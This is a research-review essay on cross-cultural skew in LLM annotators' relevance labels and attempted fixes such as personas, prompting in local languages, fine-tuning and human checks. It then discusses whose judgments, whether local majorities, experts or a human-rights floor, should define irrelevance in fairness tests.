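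There is evidence that models already ignore differences between social groups that some people want them to recognize. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks. The researchers then wrote questions for which they considered different treatment correct, such as whether a shop that bans headwear must make an exception for a hijab or a baseball cap. The same two models rarely scored above 0.75 on these questions. Prompts telling models to be unbiased lowered the scores in nearly every case.

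The researchers acknowledge that their benchmarks probably rest on Western norms, and some of the answers scored as correct reflect their own values. A population that rejects affirmative action would disagree with some of this scoring and accept answers that were marked wrong. The study also tested finished models, so it can't show that training on invariance caused the low scores.

The lost sensitivity may be recoverable. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should affect the judgment before answering. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that models can often recognize a relevant difference but default to equal treatment. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the internal components that carry hints to the answer still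 worked after training. If moral features behave the same way, training a model on skewed labels might suppress its response to dependents without erasing it. Nobody has yet tested this by training a model on one population's relevance labels and asking another population to judge its verdicts.

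## Attempts to correct the skew

An auditor who finds a skew in a model annotator's relevance labels can change how the model answers, add other models, or bring in people. The simplest remedies take one line in a prompt, and the most demanding require recruiting people in several countries. Researchers have tested versions of all of them, but on survey answers, etiquette and taste rather than relevance labels, so anyone who adopts one should measure the labels again.

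### Asking in another language

Arabic text comes mostly from Arabic speakers, so a model prompted in Arabic might draw on their views. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), an early comparison of English and Arabic, reported that the languages of the prompt and the training text both affected how well a model matched survey answers.

Newer models give less reason for optimism. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They calculated whether each kind of prompt brought a model closer to the people in question:

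directional alignment = distance from default answer to people − distance from new answer to people

The default is the model's answer in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive result means the new answer was closer.

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays someone from the country | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
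| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone brought only Gemini closer, and only slightly, though it changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. An auditor who translated the annotator's instructions and got different labels could easily mistake the change for an improvement. Zewail et al. and Vicario et al. also found that using local languages left much of the gap in place.

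*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports a more positive result. Models' answers to the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey resembled Americans' answers more than Chinese people's, but asking in Chinese narrowed the difference. This is compatible with Wedgwood and colleagues' finding, because a model can become less like Americans without becoming more like anyone in China, and their measure doesn't count that as an improvement.

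Translation can also change how well a model writes. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that small and mid-sized models' answers to open-ended questions varied by language in both quality and the cultural context they drew on. Some new labels might therefore be mistakes by a model working in a language it handles less well.

### Naming the population

A prompt can also tell the model whose view to take. The best-known test of this is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which covered OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The team asked each model ten survey questions that place a country on a two-dimensional map of values, then measured how far its answers fell from those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.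 The team then told each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country.

This moved GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the local population in 71 to 81 percent of countries. GPT-4o's average distance from local populations fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

In some other countries, the prompt made the match much worse. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 from Finland, but when it answered as a Finn, the distance rose to 2.43, the same as the distance between its default answers and the average country. The distance also rose from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. Some losses were inevitable because a default that is already close has little room to improve, but random variation is unlikely to explain losses this large. An auditor should check the default first and name a country in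 the prompt only where the default matches poorly.

These models are old, but Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open-weight models and found the same broad pattern. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five, for example from 3.15 to 1.78 for GPT-OSS 120B. They then used software to search for better instructions, choosing the wording on some countries and testing it on others. The best version beat the handwritten prompt for every model except Llama 3.3, and reduced Llama 4's distance from 2.01 to 0.82.

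The software tuned the prompt on the same ten questions used in the test, though with different countries. A prompt tuned to reproduce answers about happiness, trust and national pride may not improve judgments about kidney patients.

A different survey gave less consistent results. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, asked eight models to answer 24 questions about work and life as people from six countries. The total distance from the target populations fell for seven models but rose by 27 percent for Llama 3.1. When the models answered as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. A prompt can therefore move a model toward a neighboring or better-documented culture, and an auditor who compares the new answers only with the target population won't notice.

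Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had found such steering erratic in their stress test. The role-play may be part of the problem. In Wedgwood and colleagues' table, asking the model for a prediction about a person from the country worked better than asking it to play that person, except with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the two tied. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

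Even with the best wording, GPT-5.4's average distance from people fell by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Rewording can't close all of the remaining gap, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, any single answer will be at least 0.4 away.

### Telling the model what people believe

An auditor who doesn't trust the model's knowledge of a country could put the local norm into the prompt. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host whether to open it right away. The documented custom is to open it later. Three open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters gave advice in response to prompts that named no country,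 named the country, included the true norm, or included a false one.

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than the rest by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. In all three models, naming the United States changed the internal activity just before each answer less than naming any of the other 74 countries did. A model with no country in its prompt was therefore already in much the same state as one answering for Americans.

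Naming a true norm along with the country raised the share of fitting advice to between 93 and 96 percent. A false norm reduced it to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen, lower than when no country was named.

The models could still produce good advice after reading a false norm. In cases where Llama gave good advice when given only the country, it still did so only 25.5 percent of the time after reading a false norm. When the researchers blocked the model from using the false sentence as it wrote, the figure rose to 88.9 percent. The way a norm was presented affected the advice more than whether it was true. On a smaller sample, attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs reduced good advice to between 5 and 8 percent in every model, while adding that the user doubted it raised the figure to between 43 and 91 percent.

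This makes it risky to include a confident claim about a population in the prompt for a relevance audit. If the prompt states that people in a community think dependents should make no difference, the annotating model will probably label dependents irrelevant, even if the claim is wrong and the model has evidence to the contrary. The audit would then repeat the assumption it was supposed to test. The finding comes from small models answering questions about etiquette, with all the norms taken from one reference work, so larger models may be less likely to follow such claims.

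### How a persona becomes a stereotype

Suppose that 60 percent of a population think a patient's dependents should count in kidney allocation and 40 percent think they should not. By default, a model calls dependents irrelevant, which matches the 40 percent. When asked to answer as a member of the population, it calls them relevant every time, which matches the 60 percent. Its score improves, but it now disagrees with the 40 percent it used to match, and its labels still don't show that the population is divided.

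This is the best case, because the model was right about the majority. A model can also exaggerate a population's views, because it learns about them partly from outsiders, who tend to write about whatever seems distinctive. Durmus and colleagues' model did this when it answered for Russians about sex between unmarried adults. In both cases, simulated people agree with each other more than real people do.

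Using many personas instead of one might restore the variety, but the result depends on who writes them. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, had GPT-OSS 20B write a persona for each of 93,312 combinations of values, such as very religious and distrustful of strangers. The model chose each persona's country and job. The personas came mainly from North America and Europe, with the United States the most common country, and about a fifth worked in education. An auditor who asks a model for a varied panel may therefore get one that reflects the model's own skew.

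Real survey responses are a better starting point. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) drew value profiles from the target population's survey answers and turned each into a short persona description. Averaging a model's answers over these personas reduced its errors across countries, most of all for under-represented populations. A further adjustment brought the spread of the answers close to the spread among people.

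Personas built from averages lose much of this benefit. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes four personas per country for use with the MultiTP dilemmas: one for each of three age groups and one for the whole population. If half of an age group rates something 1 and the other half rates it 10, averaging gives the persona a view near the middle that nobody in the group holds. The survey behind these personas covers topics such as religion and trust, so the model still has to guess what such a person would think about sparing the young or the fit.

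### Two juries and six judges

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had people and models judge the same new material and tested several remedies on it. Survey studies, by contrast, usually compare a model with people who answered a questionnaire for some other purpose. The benchmark, VOIR DIRE, contains 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with Chinese. Each image comes with a question, such as how good a dish looks or how suitable an outfit is, to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5.

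Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated every image. Agreement within each group was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups did not agree with each other. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups could tell which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its quality or suitability.

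Six models that can read images then rated everything. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout come from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash come from Chinese ones. Each model received ten prompts, which were in English or Chinese and assigned either no persona or a short or detailed American or Chinese persona. The table shows the average error in points.

| Images | Models against US annotators | Models against Chinese annotators | The two groups of people against each other |
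|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Overall, the models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, contrary to the usual picture of a Western lean. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' avoidance of low ratings, which brought them closer to whichever group was more permissive, rather than to Chinese taste. The models gave a 1 or 2 in only 6 to 16 percent of cases. The Americans gave an average of 2 or less to 213 of the images, but the models rated these that low only 10 to 24 percent of the time.

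Lee and colleagues note, for example, that Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China see it as fresh and reliable. Suppose that American annotators rate a picture of it 2 and Chinese annotators rate it 4. A model that rates nearly everything 4 would match the Chinese annotators and differ from the Americans by two points, even if its rating had nothing to do with the food. The models' actual average rating for Chinese images was 3.84.

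The results for the American images support this explanation. On those images, the models were slightly closer to the Americans, who liked American images much more than Chinese ones. The team also tried 30 pairs of real photographs. The models leaned toward the Chinese annotators by 0.18 points on the Chinese photographs and toward the Americans by 0.39 on the American ones, a slight American lean on average. Which group the models lean toward overall therefore depends on the choice of images.

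#### What personas changed

Lee and colleagues also placed the models' ratings on a scale from −1, the Chinese annotators' view, to +1, the American view. For Chinese images, the average over all ten prompts was −0.35. An American persona moved the average to −0.20, still closer to the Chinese view. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13. The language of the prompt and the amount of detail in the persona made little difference.

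The researchers conclude that the models have two separate faults, a reluctance to give low ratings and a default toward one culture's norms, and that partly correcting the first with a persona exposed the second. Their evidence that the second fault is separate is not so strong. Even with an American persona, the models gave low ratings only 22 to 27 percent of the time to images the Americans disliked. Most of the reluctance persisted and could explain much of the remaining lean.

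#### What examples changed

Showing a model how a population judges similar cases should teach it both the population's taste and how that population uses the rating scale. Lee and colleagues put five example images before each question, one for each rating from 1 to 5, with ratings from American annotators in some versions and Chinese annotators in others.

The examples made the skew worse, moving the position on Chinese images from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. Low ratings did not become more common, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Switching the examples between American and Chinese annotators' ratings moved the result by 0.04 at most. Adding examples to an American persona moved the position from −0.20 back to between −0.30 and −0.37.

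If the examples had taught the models a population's taste, American and Chinese ratings would have pushed them in different directions. An auditor can run the same check on a relevance annotator by giving it examples from one population, then from another, and comparing the labels. If both sets change the labels in the same way, the model has not learned either population's view. However, five images are few to infer a taste from, and the study did not test larger sets.

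#### How far the study applies

Disliking a picture of a meal is not a moral judgment, let alone a relevance judgment. The researchers also chose many of the items to split the two groups, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical of Americans and Chinese people. The team recruited all ten annotators through university-affiliated groups. They were all between 24 and 30 and familiar with both cultures, so they were probably more alike than their compatriots are.

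The explanation for the models' lean may still apply to relevance ratings. A model that avoids the lowest point on a relevance scale would rate nearly everything as at least slightly relevant, so its ratings would seem to match those of whichever population considers the most features relevant. Overusing the lowest point would make the ratings seem to match those of a population that considers few features relevant. An auditor can detect either tendency by including features that every population rates at the same end of the scale, such as the hospital's name.

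### Panels of models from different countries

*Jury Duty* gives little support to the idea of balancing a panel by mixing American and Chinese models, which might work if each model leaned toward its home country. After accounting for differences between images and prompts, American and Chinese models differed by only about 0.1 points in how much closer they were to one group of annotators than to the other. On Chinese images, both kinds of model leaned toward the Chinese annotators, so averaging them would have left most of the lean in place.

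Other studies find that models' values do not closely follow their makers' nationality. In Luther and Brown's survey, when no country was named, the values of the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China's than from any other country's. Results from Nguyen and Ahmad and from Buyl and colleagues also suggested that including a Chinese model adds more variety on politics than on family life.

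Averaging scores removes only the errors that the judges don't share. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared how five American and Chinese models and representatives of five African communities scored AI-generated stories for fit with the local culture. All five models' scores correlated strongly with the representatives' scores for the Luo community (0.82 to 0.89) and weakly for the amaXhosa (0.26 to 0.40). For Xichangana stories, the models scored 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives did, so averaging the models' scores would not remove the error.

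The Xichangana representatives also agreed poorly with each other (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which helps explain the models' low correlations for that community but not why every model erred in the same direction.

Agreement within a panel of model judges is weak evidence that the panel is right. In *M-GATE* (2026), small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether a text had kept its meaning after translation into another language and back. The models agreed with each other more (0.82) than the three professional annotators did (0.69). Their average correlated well with the annotators' (0.78), but the task was to compare two English texts, and cultural values mattered little to it. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which used Llama and DeepSeek models to score other models for individualism, warns that both judges may share the bias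 under study.

A mixed panel can still help if the auditor looks for disagreement. When a Chinese and an American model label a character's duty to an uncle differently, that feature is a good candidate for human review. But the auditor will miss features that both models mislabel in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested such a panel on relevance labels, so the number of missed features is unknown.

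### Fine-tuning on local answers

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a population's judgments. It requires thousands of human answers and either access to the model's weights or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment showed that fine-tuning can make a model's choices more like those of a particular group.

The main risk is that the model learns the majority answer and loses everyone else's. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and tested them on six new questions. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and the model had to predict the answer. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions with that of the real answers:

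spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as people's, and 0 means that it gave everyone the same answer.

The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, predicted 49.7 percent of answers correctly before this training and 57.9 percent after it, while the spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For comparison, always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6 percent, and giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2 percent with no spread at all. Training therefore moved the model toward a rule that ignores individual differences. However, the distance between the predicted and real distributions also fell, from 0.69 to 0.55, so the predictions became more realistic in that respect.

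The trained model kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread for WEIRD countries but only 11 percent for Nigeria. If Nigerians were evenly split between 2 and 4 on a five-point relevance scale, a model choosing between the same two ratings would keep 11 percent of the spread by giving one of them to about 997 of every 1,000 simulated Nigerians. Its ratings would be correct for about half of them, and an auditor would see near-unanimity in an evenly split population.

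Most of the narrowing happened before the survey training. The base model's answers varied more than people's (1.22), and ordinary instruction training alone cut this to 0.59. Sampling answers more randomly did not restore the variety. Mixing in predictions from a model without this training raised the overall figure from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of answers, but the figure for Nigeria was still only 0.36. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), using the same survey, also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity.

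Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to accept false claims about local norms. When Arif and colleagues trained their three models on good advice for named countries, the share of fitting advice rose by 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points. But when the prompt contained a false norm, good advice became rarer, falling from 17 to 6 percent for Llama. Adding examples that rejected false norms raised that figure to 85 percent, and the improvement carried over to countries that were not in the training data. However, the models then followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training. A developer who wants an annotator to learn local views therefore has to include examples that reject misleading claims as well as examples of correct advice.

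### Checking the model with people

People who belong to a population can report their own relevance judgments, while no prompt can guarantee that a model will reproduce them. The usual objection to asking people is cost. Lee and colleagues spent about $1,700 on nearly 188,000 model ratings, or roughly a cent each, while they paid annotators $20 an hour. This difference makes it tempting to have a second model review the first one's labels and call in people only when it finds a problem.

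*JuICE* (2026) tested whether a model can notice cultural problems in a text. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, 44 in all, marked mistakes in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. Two models marked them as well, and a mistake entered the dataset only if every human reviewer accepted it. Ten other models then tried to find the 7,470 marked passages. Their score was

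F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's marks that matched an accepted mistake, and recall is the share of accepted mistakes that it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. No model found more than 48 percent of the mistakes that people had spotted themselves.

The models were better at catching grammatical and plain factual errors than errors of meaning. One Indonesian story used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The six best models had recall between 0.25 and 0.55 for mistakes of this kind, and between 0.19 and 0.31 for missing cultural context.

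A model annotator could make the same mistake in an invariance test. Asked to add a trivial detail to a story about two sisters quarreling, it might add the smell of jasmine. An Indonesian reader could take this as a sign that someone has just died, which would change how harshly they judge either sister. A reviewing model would probably miss it too. Giving one of the models definitions and examples of such mistakes raised its F1 only from 0.43 to 0.44, because it found more mistakes but also wrongly flagged more passages.

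Native speakers working alone missed things as well. They found an average of 2.3 mistakes per response, while the finished dataset contains 7.1 per response, so the models apparently pointed out many that people accepted only after seeing them. This supports having models suggest features that might matter and people decide whether they do. People also need to be able to add their own features, since the models were weakest on missing context. However, the reviewers came largely from universities, and requiring them all to agree excludes the points on which a population is divided.

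A limited budget may cover only a sample. Ziaei cites work by Krsteski and colleagues in which estimates from simulated survey answers were off by 24 to 86 percent, and the remedy was to adjust them using real answers. In its simplest form, such a correction is

corrected share = model's share over all features + (people's share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 60 percent of 1,000 features irrelevant. In a random sample of 100, the model labels 62 irrelevant and people label 50 irrelevant, so the corrected share is 60 − (62 − 50) = 48 percent. This estimates how many features the population would label irrelevant, but it doesn't identify which of the other 900 labels are wrong, and those labels still determine what the test counts as a failure.

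## Choosing and reporting whose judgments define irrelevance

Suppose an audit finds that a model annotator labels an applicant's sex irrelevant to who should get a job, and that most people in one country agree while most people in another do not. The auditor knows whose judgments the model resembles, but not whether those people are right about this. Jin and colleagues warn that their trolley data describe human choices and do not prescribe how systems should act. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats human preferences as evidence about what AI should aim at, but not as the final standard.

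Populations disagree about whether sex is relevant. Pew Research Center's *Key findings on Indian attitudes toward gender roles* (2022) reports on face-to-face interviews with 29,999 Indian adults, 80% of whom agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Anyone who agrees with this statement thinks sex is relevant.

An evaluator might ask a model to fill the last place in a public job scheme in India, choosing between a man and a woman who are equally qualified. The evaluator then swaps the applicants' sexes and changes nothing else. If the model chooses the man both times, it has picked a different applicant after the swap. Whether this is a failure depends on who decides if sex is relevant to the choice.

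### The people the system serves

The scheme spends Indian public money and affects Indian lives, so Indians have a strong claim to decide which facts about applicants should count. Neither a model's developer nor a panel of crowdworkers abroad has such a mandate. Local people also know things that outsiders miss. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age is incompetent. But if the people the scheme serves decide, sex counts as relevant here, and a model that gives every scarce job to a man passes the evaluation.

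The main objection is that a majority can use a feature against people it outvotes. Many of the people who would lose in this case share the majority's view. Pew Research Center found that 76 percent of Indian women agreed with the statement about scarce jobs, and that men and women differed significantly in only 11 of 34 countries. But the woman who loses the place may not have agreed, and other women's opinions are a poor reason to turn her down.

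One person's judgments can also conflict. Eight in ten Indian adults said it was very important for women to have the same rights as men, and eight in ten agreed that men should have more rights to a job than women when jobs are scarce. If 80 percent gave each answer, at least 60 percent gave both, so an auditor could get many of the same people to label gender relevant or irrelevant by choosing which question to ask. Answers also differed between religious groups in India. Sixty-one percent of Muslims said that men should be mainly responsible for earning a family's money, compared with 17 percent of Sikhs.

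### Only what everyone calls irrelevant

An evaluator could avoid taking sides by testing only features that every consulted population considers irrelevant. Any failure would then be a failure by every population's standards. The name of the office that runs the scheme, for example, would probably stay in the test.

If a feature is tested only when every population consulted judges it irrelevant, the applicants' sex would not be tested, because a single population could veto it. A model that always chose men would then get a report showing no bias, because nobody had checked. Each additional population can only shorten the list of tested features, so wider consultation makes the test fairer but less informative. The removed features may include the ones that people most often use to discriminate.

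People can also appear to agree while meaning different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that truthfulness looks like a universal demand, but that people have different ideas of what makes something true. Similarly, two populations might agree that "family background" should not affect who gets a job, while one is thinking of caste and the other of wealth. Asking about the exact edit removes some of this ambiguity.

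### Experts and theories

Experts could help if people disagree about relevance because they disagree about facts. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, uses to inform bail decisions. Participants rated how fair it was to use each kind and whether it had each of eight properties, such as being reliable, private or within the defendant's control. A single simple model predicted 87 to 88 percent of the fairness judgments from the property ratings. People therefore seemed to disagree mainly about which properties the information had, and to reason from those properties to fairness in much the same way.

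In the job scheme, someone might favor men because they believe men support more relatives. A labor economist could check whether that is true. If it is, the fact that matters is how many people depend on each applicant, and the evaluator can give both applicants the same number of dependents and ask again whether sex matters.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, relevance was one of the eight properties, and people who had already decided that a feature was unfair may have called it irrelevant to be consistent. Second, facts can't settle every dispute, because someone may simply believe that the earner in a household should be a man.

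Experts need a moral theory to judge which features are morally relevant, and theories disagree about this. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) adds that there is no general method for identifying these features. Choosing the experts therefore partly means choosing the theory.

### A floor of rights

An evaluator could also decide that some features are irrelevant whatever surveys find. Article 2 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out distinctions by sex in the enjoyment of rights, and Article 23 includes the right to work. By this standard, the model fails the job test even if 80 percent of the public approves of its choice. The best argument for such a rule is that rights exist partly to protect people, like the woman in the job scheme, from majorities.

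Kazeev and Phan argue for a floor of this kind. They point out that a system that faithfully reflected every population's values would have to endorse caste segregation or wife-beating wherever most people accept it. Their own floor, however, requires only competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they chose because each can be checked against something other than opinion. They concede that gender roles have no such benchmark. A law that openly and predictably put men first could satisfy all four requirements, so the job scheme needs a floor with more moral content, such as a list of protected features.

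Even that minimum would leave most features undecided. The Declaration does not name caste, although "birth" and "social origin" in Article 2 plausibly cover it, and it does not settle whether a kidney patient's dependents should count.

A ban on discrimination does not always require invariance either. If a scheme reserves places for women or for disadvantaged castes, sex or caste is supposed to affect the decision in one direction. The evaluator should then count only changes that hurt the protected group, much as the bail experiment counted only changes in the wrong direction.

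### Is a Western lean worth keeping?

A model's Western lean might protect rights if people in Western countries reject discriminatory statements more often. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this idea on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages. They had each model answer the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 66 countries.

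They also gave each country a WEIRD score from 0 to 1. The score averages five measures on a common scale: whether the country is Western, its years of schooling, industrial performance, income per person and political rights. Germany scored 0.92, Canada 0.86, Japan 0.67, Jordan 0.29, Kenya 0.21 and Pakistan 0.16.

To measure a model's lean, the researchers ranked the countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then compared this ranking with one for each WEIRD trait. Ignoring ties, their measure is

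correlation = (pairs of countries in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

GPT-3.5's correlation with schooling was 0.24, so the two rankings agreed on about 62 percent of pairs. BLOOM's was 0.16, or 58 percent of pairs. The correlations with political rights were the strongest, at 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for BLOOM.

Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one. In the table, the second column shows the average of each model's five correlations, and the other columns show the percentage of its answers that counted as violations.

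| Model | Average WEIRD correlation | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report a trade-off in which the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. This holds in comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 leaned just as far toward WEIRD countries and violated the Universal Declaration about as often as Qwen (13.9 and 14.0 percent). Violation rates for that declaration averaged 13.5 percent for the three more WEIRD models and 14.8 percent for the other two. For the ASEAN declaration, the more WEIRD models had the higher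 average, 15.3 percent compared with about 14 percent.

These differences are based on a small number of answers. The published percentages imply roughly 350 answers per model, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration is about 13 answers.

Some of those answers may not be violations. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judging models counted this as a violation of political rights. But the question was about how often this happens, not whether it should. The researchers checked 150 judgments by hand and found 91 percent of them correct. If about 14 percent of the sampled answers were violations, a judge that labeled every answer a non-violation would have been right 86 percent of the time.

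The survey item closest to the job scheme was that men, not women, should bring in the money for the family. GPT-3.5 agreed with it, as did Qwen, so a WEIRD lean did not protect women here. The lean also includes opinions that have little to do with rights, such as confidence in institutions like the police. GPT-3.5 expressed "quite a lot" of confidence in them, as 60 percent of Germans did.

Results from newer models give even less reason to rely on a Western lean. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions designed to provoke rights violations to four models and had two experts label the answers. xAI's Grok 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both American, had by far the most answers that conflicted with the Declaration, at 42.1 and 35.8 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for ChatGPT and 10.2 percent for Fanar, a Qatari model. Fanar's figure makes it look better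 than it was, because 12.5 percent of its answers were refusals or otherwise impossible to judge, and only half of its answers fully respected the Declaration, compared with 73 percent of ChatGPT's.

Zhou and colleagues' findings therefore support a narrow floor of rights, which an evaluator can check directly, but not a general Western lean.

### Who wrote the floor, and who applies it

Critics object that human rights documents are products of Western culture, so a floor based on them would reintroduce the skew. In an exchange published by Harvard Law School, the legal scholar Makau Mutua argues that the drafters, whatever their nationalities, worked from a "Eurocentric template".

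Defenders reply that the history is more mixed. *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* (Roth, 2023) describes its subjects, a Chinese and a Lebanese philosopher, as two of the main drafters. According to the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History, Chang argued that relying too heavily on Christianity and "western civilisation" amounted to religious intolerance, and kept a reference to the law of nature out of the preamble. Subedi (2025) questions whether the values people call Western began only in the West.

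The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* notes that the United Nations, by then much larger, unanimously approved the two follow-up covenants 18 years later. In the Harvard exchange, Mary Ann Glendon adds that most newly independent countries adopted constitutions with similar rights. Cao, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, warns that people have repeatedly appealed to culture to keep the Declaration from being applied to practices that subordinate women.

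These replies work well for a broad rule such as the ban on sex discrimination. But governments cast those votes, and the Indian survey shows how far public opinion can differ from a principle its government has accepted. The replies also do less to defend detailed interpretations, which Glendon says the documents leave largely open. For instance, Raad and colleagues' experts marked models down for saying that police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Many people who support the Declaration would disagree with the experts' interpretation.

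Leaving the interpretation to a model does not solve this problem. Raad and colleagues gave model judges the same instructions and the same 711 borderline answers. GPT-4o-mini classified 62 percent of the answers as violations, while Fanar accepted 91 percent.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) also found that eleven models consistently accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and that most accepted limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The right to work is an economic right, so a model applying the floor to the job scheme in Hindi might be especially willing to accept limits on it. People, rather than a model, should therefore write the list of protected features.

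### A threshold rule

No single answer is enough, but an evaluator can combine a floor with a survey:

1. Before collecting any judgments, list the features that the relevant law or rights document protects. Test these whatever the survey finds, and report them separately.
2. For every other feature, and for the protected ones too, ask each population whether the exact edit should make a difference. Record the share who say that it should not.
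3. Set a threshold in advance, such as 80 percent. A feature enters the common test only if its share reaches the threshold in every population.
4. Report every other feature as disputed, with separate results for each population.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a similar approach, which counts how many people consider a feature fair to use, and how many still would if it made decisions more accurate or increased the disparity between groups. The paper warns that such counts can carry people's prejudices into the system, which is why the protected features need their own list.

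Suppose an evaluator surveys 400 people in each of three populations about the job scheme. In population A, 93 percent say that an applicant's sex should make no difference, compared with 84 percent in B and 22 percent in C. Sex misses the 80 percent threshold because of C, so the evaluator leaves it out of the common test.

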